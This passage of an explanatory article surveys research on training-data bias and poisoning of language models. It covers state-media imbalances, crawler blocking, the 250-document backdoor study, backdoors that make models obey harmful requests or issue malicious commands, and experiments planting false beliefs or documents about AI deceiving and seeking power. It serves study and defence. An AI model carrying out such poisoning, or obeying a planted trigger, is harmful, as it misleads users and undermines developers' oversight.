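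The volume of text also differs greatly between opposing governments. Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They used a language model to extract individual statements and sorted these into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained statements only from the Russian side. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements. Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. The numbers of articles were much closer in the two countries' own languages, at 31,000 in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian.

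This comparison leaves out private newspapers, Wikipedia and foreign coverage, so it does not mean that a model is trained on 50 Russian accounts of Crimea for every Ukrainian one. The imbalance would matter more for events that only the two governments' outlets reported.

The dataset also shows that repeated crawls can add multiple copies of the same page. Unlike the Olmo 3 team, FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, because models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated text performed worse. As a result, the 79 million English articles in the state media dataset come from 21 million distinct web addresses. An article that Common Crawl captured 17 times, as it did the RT article, could appear several times in such a corpus even if its publisher posted it only once.

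### Which publishers block AI crawlers

Website owners can use robots.txt, a public file that lists which programs may visit which pages, to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally followed these requests.

Reputable publishers are far more likely than unreliable ones to ask AI crawlers not to visit their sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

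Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites that excluded Common Crawl's crawler rose from 4.8% to 48.3%, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 1.0% to 3.1%.

Some sites also refuse to send pages to crawlers that identify themselves, regardless of their robots.txt rules. Reputable and misinformation sites differed less on this measure. About a quarter of each group refused requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, although reputable sites were more likely to refuse a second Anthropic crawler. The misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest.

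Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar gap for OpenAI's training crawler. It was blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low. They also found that the highly rated outlets' share of tokens in FineWeb fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release, but they do not claim that blocking caused the fall. They report growth in highly partisan text as well, though their figures for it are less reliable because they differ between parts of the paper.

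Developers with licensing agreements may keep more access to reputable news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but excluded others. The shortage of such news is therefore likely to be worse for open projects and smaller companies that depend on Common Crawl.

Old articles from sites that now block Common Crawl mostly remain available, because Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt file when it visits and does not remove earlier copies. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, come from such sites. The shortage of articles from these sites should therefore be greatest for recent events, which are also a natural subject for a flood of text.

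A developer can apply websites' current opt-out requests to pages that were crawled earlier. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, did this for the FineWeb and FineWeb-2 datasets. Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report a larger loss of tokens in English than in other languages.

Fan and colleagues tested such a policy by removing the sites that had opted out from FineWeb-Edu, which shrank it by 8%. The mix of subjects hardly changed, though the share of news articles fell and that of personal blogs rose. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. Average scores on general knowledge tests were almost identical, at 42.5% with the opted-out sites and 42.8% without them. However, the model trained without them was worse at judging factual claims altered to mislead it.

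Removing a further 1,158 news publishers barely changed the general scores, which Fan and colleagues attribute partly to republished articles. That is reassuring about well-known facts, but these tests provide little evidence about obscure ones. If only three newspapers have investigated a rumour and all three block crawlers, a corpus may contain the rumour without the correction.

### Political content and models' answers

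Audits can also compare the balance of opinion in a corpus with the opinions a model expresses. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for three open models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

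| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Comparisons of answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

Political documents were a small minority in every sample, averaging 5.4% of the pretraining samples and about 2.5% of the post-training ones. The imbalance between left-leaning and right-leaning documents may be larger than measured, because in a test the classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones.

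Ceron and colleagues measured the models' opinions by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They grouped the answers into eight policy areas, such as migration and environmental protection, and scored the training documents on the same areas. The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Olmo 3 already showed a correlation of 0.92 before post-training. Pythia's correlation was weaker, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, because that model gave many unusable answers.

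Source-frequency bias would produce this result, but each correlation is calculated from only eight policy areas. The four pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Olmo 3's answers would probably match Falcon2's corpus almost as well as Olmo 3's own. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish the effect of a particular corpus from that of a general leaning in English web text. Separating the two would require training the same model on different mixtures of text.

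## Training experiments with hidden triggers

Researchers can test cause and effect directly by adding known documents to a corpus and training models on it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, they planted a backdoor that a trigger phrase would set off. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the results in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

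Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus. At that rate, the corpus for Souly and colleagues' largest model would have contained about 155,000 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether a few hundred would be enough.

### How the experiment worked

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing power. At that ratio, the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, which made eight combinations. It tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500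 poisoned documents and trained each version three times with different random settings, producing 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, and then produces nonsense. According to Anthropic, an attacker might put the trigger on a website to make a chatbot unusable whenever it retrieves that site. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a base model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

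The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives each token in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Random text scores very high because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

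### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

None of the models learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. The table gives approximate results for 250 documents and the standard amount of text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Progress through training when gibberish appeared | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
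| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

Poisoned documents were more than 20 times rarer in the largest model's training data than in the smallest model's, but the smallest model learned the behaviour last and showed it least. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

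The three larger models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 110 to 150 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 190. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped a little short of the number needed.

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other as models grow. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. The runs with half and double the standard amount of text help to separate these effects because they change the amount of clean text but not the size of the model. In those runs, the gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much text there was. Extra clean text therefore did little to dilute the poison, at least over that fourfold range, which left little dilution for a larger model to offset.

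### Switching languages and fine-tuning

To check that the result did not depend on gibberish, the team planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. It resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a copy saved halfway through pretraining. The poisoned share of the new text ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the text.

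The attack sometimes required more than 250 poisoned examples. In one test, the researchers used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, a batch being the group of passages a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The model switched languages reliably after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, so the same documents should be more effective when spread through the corpus.

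The team also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It trained an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed for the backdoor to work. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, across the same range of dataset sizes.

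The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number rose from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" only when the amount of clean data varies, and a different training recipe can change it several-fold.

The fine-tuning results say little about flooding the web, because developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves or buy it from contractors.

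### How long the backdoor lasts

After planting the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poison. In the fine-tuning tests, a backdoor planted at the start had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

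Training against the behaviour itself worked much faster. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. This test favours the defender because the examples addressed exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A real developer would not know what an attacker had planted, although safety training does cover harmful requests in general.

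Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues fits this pattern. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors that made a model obey harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished chatbot.

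### Can 250 documents change what a model believes?

The number 250 soon appeared in discussions of propaganda. DFRLab cited it in its audit of Pravda articles, writing that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The Independent quoted Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the study and thought it would be relatively easy to create "250 poisoned Wikipedia articles". A reader could easily conclude that 250 articles are enough to change what a chatbot says about a war or an election.

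The experiment does not support that conclusion. No other documents competed with the planted ones, whereas a false account of a war competes with all the accurate ones. The backdoor was also designed to have no effect on ordinary prompts, but a propagandist needs to reach people who ask ordinary questions. Gibberish is not a claim, so producing it does not show what the model treats as true.

The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 31 times as many parameters, and Olmo 3 was trained on about 23 times as much text, 5.9 trillion tokens. The constant count could well hold at that scale, since it showed no sign of weakening between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but Anthropic calls this unclear.

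Anthropic also doubts that the result applies to more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did plant backdoors that made models obey harmful requests, but only through fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, mentions that a backdoor might leak sensitive data, but none of the 72 models was trained to do that.

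### Later experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a malicious command when a trigger appeared.

Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 short documents, was enough to make the models issue the command when triggered. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time on average. All three models had trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so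 the comparison supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same examples. However, results varied widely between repeated runs, ranging from 24% to 84% for the middle model.

Hu and colleagues made five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, and after post-training none of the agents ever issued the command in the tests. This is weaker evidence against Souly and colleagues' 2025 result than it seems, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, and in four runs with 2,500 the attack succeeded between 0% and 1.4% of the time. Training a model to issue a malicious command evidently takes far more poisoned text than training it to produce gibberish, at least in models of this size.

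These runs cannot show whether the harmful behaviour depends on the number of documents or on their share of the training text. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each result comes from a single run, and the larger models trained on more clean text.

Unlike in the German-language test, post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the more effective trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the model was trained to imitate example conversations. Hu and colleagues think the base model had learned the rule but not the conversation format in which to apply it. Their post-training data taught the model to use commands and behave safely, but did not contradict the planted rule. Many developers also finish pretraining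 on a smaller set of high-quality text, and it is unknown whether a backdoor would survive that stage.

The form of the documents mattered as much as the size of the model. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3.2%. This is relevant to flooding, which also relies on prose that presents something as fact. But the rule concerned a fixed response to a trigger, and no other documents disputed it.

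Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 600 exchanges in which a user named Michael asks for a kind of bird and receives an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier researchers had found that such training can make some models answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. Qwen3-8B did so in about 8% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 exchanges in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

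The researchers attribute this to the contrast that clean examples provide. If every training example mentions Michael, little in the data links the old-fashioned style to his name rather than to questions about birds. When other users receive modern names, Michael's name distinguishes the examples with old-fashioned ones. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, 600 of them produced a rate of 77%, but 100 produced only 8%.

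Even for backdoors, an attack's success can depend on the kind of clean text around the poisoned documents as well as their number, and that clean text may help the attacker. In these experiments, the effect appeared only when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated text did not produce it, so it is unclear how often this would happen in a web corpus.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training text was corrupted. They corrupted a larger fraction than backdoor studies usually do. This general damage grew with the poison rate, approximately as a power law. A small number of documents may therefore be enough for a backdoor, while general damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned.

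Hu and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters, so their work does not extend the 2025 result to larger models. No one appears to have tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant when pretraining models above 13 billion parameters.

### Why the researchers published

Publishing evidence that an attack needs only a few hundred documents could encourage people to try it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that publication helps defenders more. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the corpus and the finished model. Developers who believe that poisoning requires a large percentage of the corpus have little reason to look for so few. The researchers also withheld their code and data, and the attacks they used were already public.

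Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never the main obstacle for attackers. It says they have more difficulty getting text into a developer's corpus and then making its effect survive post-training. Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments supports the first point.

Developers can respond after an attacker has posted poisoned documents, but this helps only if they can find them. Hu and colleagues note that a filter has to catch nearly all of the documents because an attack needs so few, and that those written in ordinary prose are hard to detect. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left too few for the backdoor to work, but an attacker who expected such a filter could post 1,000 instead.

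## Training experiments on beliefs and preferences

A company that wants chatbots to recommend its printers, or a government that wants them to repeat its account of a war, has to change the answers everyone gets to ordinary questions. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents did not change those answers. Other researchers have tested how much text it takes to do so by training models on invented preferences and false facts, without any trigger, and comparing them with models trained on clean or truthful text.

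### Printers and mountains

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first such test in pretraining. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of that text. The planted text covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For products, the researchers picked the winner at random, such as HP over Epson. For facts, they always picked the false answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest or Napoleon being born before Julius Caesar.

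Each poisoned document was a short conversation in which a user asks for a comparison and an assistant gives the planted answer. The researchers generated 50 questions per comparison, using 40 for training and 10 for testing. In the test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, the planted one and its opposite.

They then post-trained the models on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Texas is more than one and a half times as large as California, but when the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas is larger, it answered that Texas is "slightly less than California in area" and invented figures for both.

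The paper counts an effect as persistent if it is measurable after post-training, which is a low bar. Its abstract mentions a poison rate of 0.001%, but the researchers tested rates below 0.1% only for a gibberish backdoor, not for beliefs.

If the 100 comparisons shared the poisoned tokens equally, each had about a million. Zhang and colleagues considered a rate of 0.1% practical because an attacker might tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus. That would poison almost 0.3% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's training mix is far smaller, and reaching 0.1% of that mix would take 5.9 billion tokens. The attack would be much easier if the number of tokens needed stayed the same regardless of the size of the mix.

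### Counting the planted tokens

Graf and colleagues, who estimated that a planted comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a corpus, also trained models on such comments. They used three of the earlier product pairs, promoting Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that praised the promoted brand for reasons such as safety or cost. They trained the models on 40 of these and tested them on the other 20.

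The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Clean base models favoured the promoted brand 52–55% of the time, close to chance.

At the lowest rate, the planted text raised that figure by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.2 points in the largest. The larger models had more training text, so the same rate gave them more planted tokens. Graf and colleagues report only rates, but multiplying each rate by the amount of training text gives the approximate counts in this table.

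| Planted tokens | Poison rate | Parameters | Shift in the base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 0.001% | 150 million | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | +16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 0.01% | 260 million | +15.1 |
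| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | +18.7 |

With 6 million to 52 million planted tokens, the shift stayed between 19 and 21 points.

The count predicts the shift much better than the rate does. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, even though the planted text was ten times rarer in the larger model's training data. But the fit is rough, since about 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. The extra clean text may have weakened the planted text's effect somewhat, or the difference could be chance, because each figure averages only three pairs of brands.

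A larger corpus should also contain more ordinary text about Citroën and Renault, so if only the number of competing documents mattered, the shift should be smaller. One possible explanation is that web pages seldom say outright that one of these brands is better than the other, so little text would directly contradict the planted text, however large the corpus. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which would offset the added competition. The first explanation would not apply to a war in which both sides publish directly opposing accounts.

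260,000 tokens is about 5,200 planted comments of average length. At a 0.13% chance of success per page, an operator would have to try about four million pages to get that many into a corpus. The same amount of text would fill 260 articles of 1,000 tokens each, but an article usually has only a few sentences about any one claim.

The experiment also repeated the same 40 texts about 130 times each to reach 260,000 tokens. Deduplication could remove most of those copies from real web data.

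### What a forced comparison measures

Both experiments scored the models by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of one in a million and the other two in a million, the test records a preference for the second, although users would almost never see either. A chatbot asked to choose between Citroën and Renault may well reply that it depends on what the driver needs, but the test doesn't allow for that answer. The rise from 52.5% to 63.7% in the largest model at the lowest rate therefore doesn't mean that 11 more users in a hundred would get a recommendation for the promoted brand.

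Forced comparisons can also understate the effect. Tian and Rizoiu used both forced comparisons and free-form answers to test models on false statements about capital cities. In three model families, some models gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one but named the false one in their free-form answers. The researchers found no cases of the opposite.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Reviewers then assessed passages written by the models for possible harm, without knowing which models had trained on the false information. Even a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety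 site. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". This kind of review shows whether a model's writing has become more dangerous, but not how often the model repeats a particular claim someone wanted to spread.

Another limitation is that small models start with little knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on only about 5% of the text in the full OLMo corpus. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A model that has learned little about which mountain is tallest is probably easier to mislead about it, and the clean models in the brand experiment had almost no preference to overcome. A current chatbot has trained on far more text about all these subjects, which probably makes it harder to mislead, but it may also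 learn more from each planted document. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### How much survives post-training

Graf and colleagues post-trained their models on example conversations from the chat and safety parts of Olmo 3's data, which contained none of the planted text. At a poison rate of 0.1%, post-training reduced the smallest model's shift from 18.6 points to 7.4, leaving 40% of it. The largest model's shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, leaving less than 15%. At a rate of 0.001%, the largest model retained about a fifth of its shift, or 2.3 points, so a hundredfold difference in planted text had little effect on that model's shift after post-training.

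The format of the planted text also affected how much of its effect survived post-training. The researchers compared conversations labelled "User" and "Assistant", questions and answers labelled "Q" and "A", and the same kind of text without labels. All three moved the base models by 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. After post-training, shifts of 2.6 and 2.2 points remained in the largest model with the labelled formats, and no effect remained with the unlabelled format. The unlabelled text looks most like a real comment and would be the hardest for a filter to catch, so an operator who wants to avoid detection may have to give up most of the effect.

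Part of this loss may come from how the researchers tested the models. They questioned each base model in the format of its planted text, but the post-trained models in a standard chat format. A preference learned in one format may be weaker in another, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

None of the formats resembles a news article, because even the unlabelled texts consist of a question and an answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on malicious commands, ordinary prose produced a far stronger backdoor after post-training than sample conversations did. It is therefore uncertain whether the effect of articles promoting a brand would fade as quickly as that of unlabelled comments.

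Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader kind of belief, how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. For one model, they added synthetic research papers, news articles and stories in which AI systems act safely. For another, they added similar documents in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. In each case, the added text made up about 1% of the total. The researchers then had each base model choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of short scenarios.

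| Added documents | Unsafe choices in scenarios the documents covered | Unsafe choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

After post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers, the model with the positive documents chose the unsafe action 9% of the time when the prompt told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The negative documents had no lasting harmful effect in this set-up, and the model trained on them even ended up safer than the one without added documents. Negative documents did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them in other ways.

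These results suggest that post-training tends to preserve shifts that agree with what it is meant to teach and undo shifts that conflict with it. Many planted claims would neither agree nor conflict. For instance, a developer's example conversations are unlikely to mention a rumour about a minor official, so they wouldn't contradict it. But in the brand experiment, most of the effect of the planted preferences disappeared even though nothing in the post-training was designed to counter them.

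This experiment also used a very large amount of text. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents in each direction for each of 2,671 scenarios, and 1% of Olmo 3's training mix would be 59 billion tokens. Adding the positive documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training produced most of the benefit with less text. A developer can easily arrange this timing, but someone posting text on the web cannot choose when a model will train on it.

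Documents used earlier in training may also influence what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models, trained them on synthetic documents about the rules the models were supposed to follow, and then trained them to behave accordingly. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents had discussed. A developer who checks only the post-training data could miss this influence.

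### False facts in later training

When a developer updates a finished model with newer text, an operator gets another chance to influence its answers. Churina and colleagues simulated such updates on Qwen2.5 models, and false answers became the most common kind only when false statements clearly outnumbered true ones. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" false answers when at least half the statements are false, but its detailed results show only 27–33% at an even split.

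The researchers wrote the statements in the style of encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts, academic papers and social media. In one example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. A full run lasted 12,000 steps of up to 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 240,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts. That is slightly less than the 260,000 tokens that moved the smallest model in the brand experiment by 9.5 points, but here the text contradicted facts the models had already learned.

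However, the experimental conditions favoured the false statements, because a real training update would mix them with billions of tokens on other topics. The researchers also did not post-train the models afterwards.

Early in training, the models could generate explanations supporting a planted answer. One wrote that helium has four protons, when it has two. Later in training, the models still gave the planted answers, but their explanations broke down into repeated phrases and fragments. This suggests that such concentrated training had damaged the models more generally.

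On standard tests, scores for common-sense reasoning fell sharply, but scores on a well-known test of truthfulness barely changed in most cases. A developer who relied on the truthfulness test could therefore miss the planted errors. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press article on the Alber study, calls for checks beyond conventional benchmarks.

Tian and Rizoiu tested a smaller amount of real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose. The researchers further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 256,000 tokens, only 4,500 of which came from the false passages. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

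The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and one of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that did not mention arson. This is closer to what a propagandist wants than a result from a forced comparison, because users would get the false story without asking about it.

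The answers were less consistent about the number of arrests than about the story. Only seven of the 15 gave 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. The researchers trained further models on rewritten passages to separate the number from the wording.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers mentioning arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
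| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 42% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 67% | 42% |

Models learned the false story from the wording alone, even when the passages gave the correct number. An audit that searched a model's answers for the false number would therefore miss many repetitions of the story.

The evidence comes from one rumour and one small model. Results varied between training runs, with two to eight of 12 answers mentioning arson arrests after training on the false posts. The model often got details wrong even after training on the corrected posts. As in the Qwen2.5 experiment, the false text came late in training and made up a large share (1.76%) of the new material. That probably explains why 4,500 tokens had a visible effect here, while 26,000 moved the smallest model in the brand experiment by only three points, although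 the two tests measure different things.

### How deep planted beliefs go

A model might repeat a false statement when asked about it directly but not use it in any other context. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether models use planted claims the way they use real knowledge, because developers might one day plant such claims for safety purposes. For training documents, they had a language model write news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers consistent with a detailed account of a world in which a claim is true.

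One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Across 24 false claims, the models generally applied the claim in such tasks, except when it contradicted basic science or history.

A model's belief in a false claim fell only slightly when it was told that it had just trained on something false and should rely on common sense. Longer reasoning also made little difference. One reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

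Slocum and colleagues then tested the models with probes, simple classifiers designed to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Standard probes mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers also trained stricter probes to detect planted falsehoods in a model with 8 billion parameters. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about slightly earlier events.

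Models held on to a false claim less firmly when it was only stated in the prompt. They used the claim in practical tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Chatbots may also readily drop false claims from articles they find through search, but the experiments used prompts written to be as convincing as possible, not real web pages.

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. Training on paraphrases of one account produced beliefs that carried over less well to other tasks than training on many kinds of document. A network that copies and translates the same articles therefore probably changes a model's beliefs less efficiently than one that publishes a range of original texts, which language models have made cheap to produce.

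These experiments set an upper limit on what a flood could achieve, because the thousands of documents for each claim all agreed with one another and none had to pass a developer's filters. The beliefs were also planted after post-training, so the experiments did not test whether they would survive it. Planted beliefs went at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones. In the brand experiment, larger models kept less of the effect, but that experiment measured what remained after post-training.

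Political attitudes can also spread to other subjects, but more weakly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift weakened as questions moved further from the original subject, but it still affected the models' performance on a test of gender bias.

### Correcting a planted belief

Models kept giving the planted answers after the false text was removed from later training. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on statements that didn't mention those countries. In one study, the number of test prompts answered with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

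Training on the correct facts worked much better, at least for direct questions. In one study, researchers had trained models on text that replaced true statements with false ones, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But in the card game, a model's yes-or-no answers determine which of eight city cards to pick, and the corrected models' answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same correction but had never trained on the falsehoods reached 88.4%.

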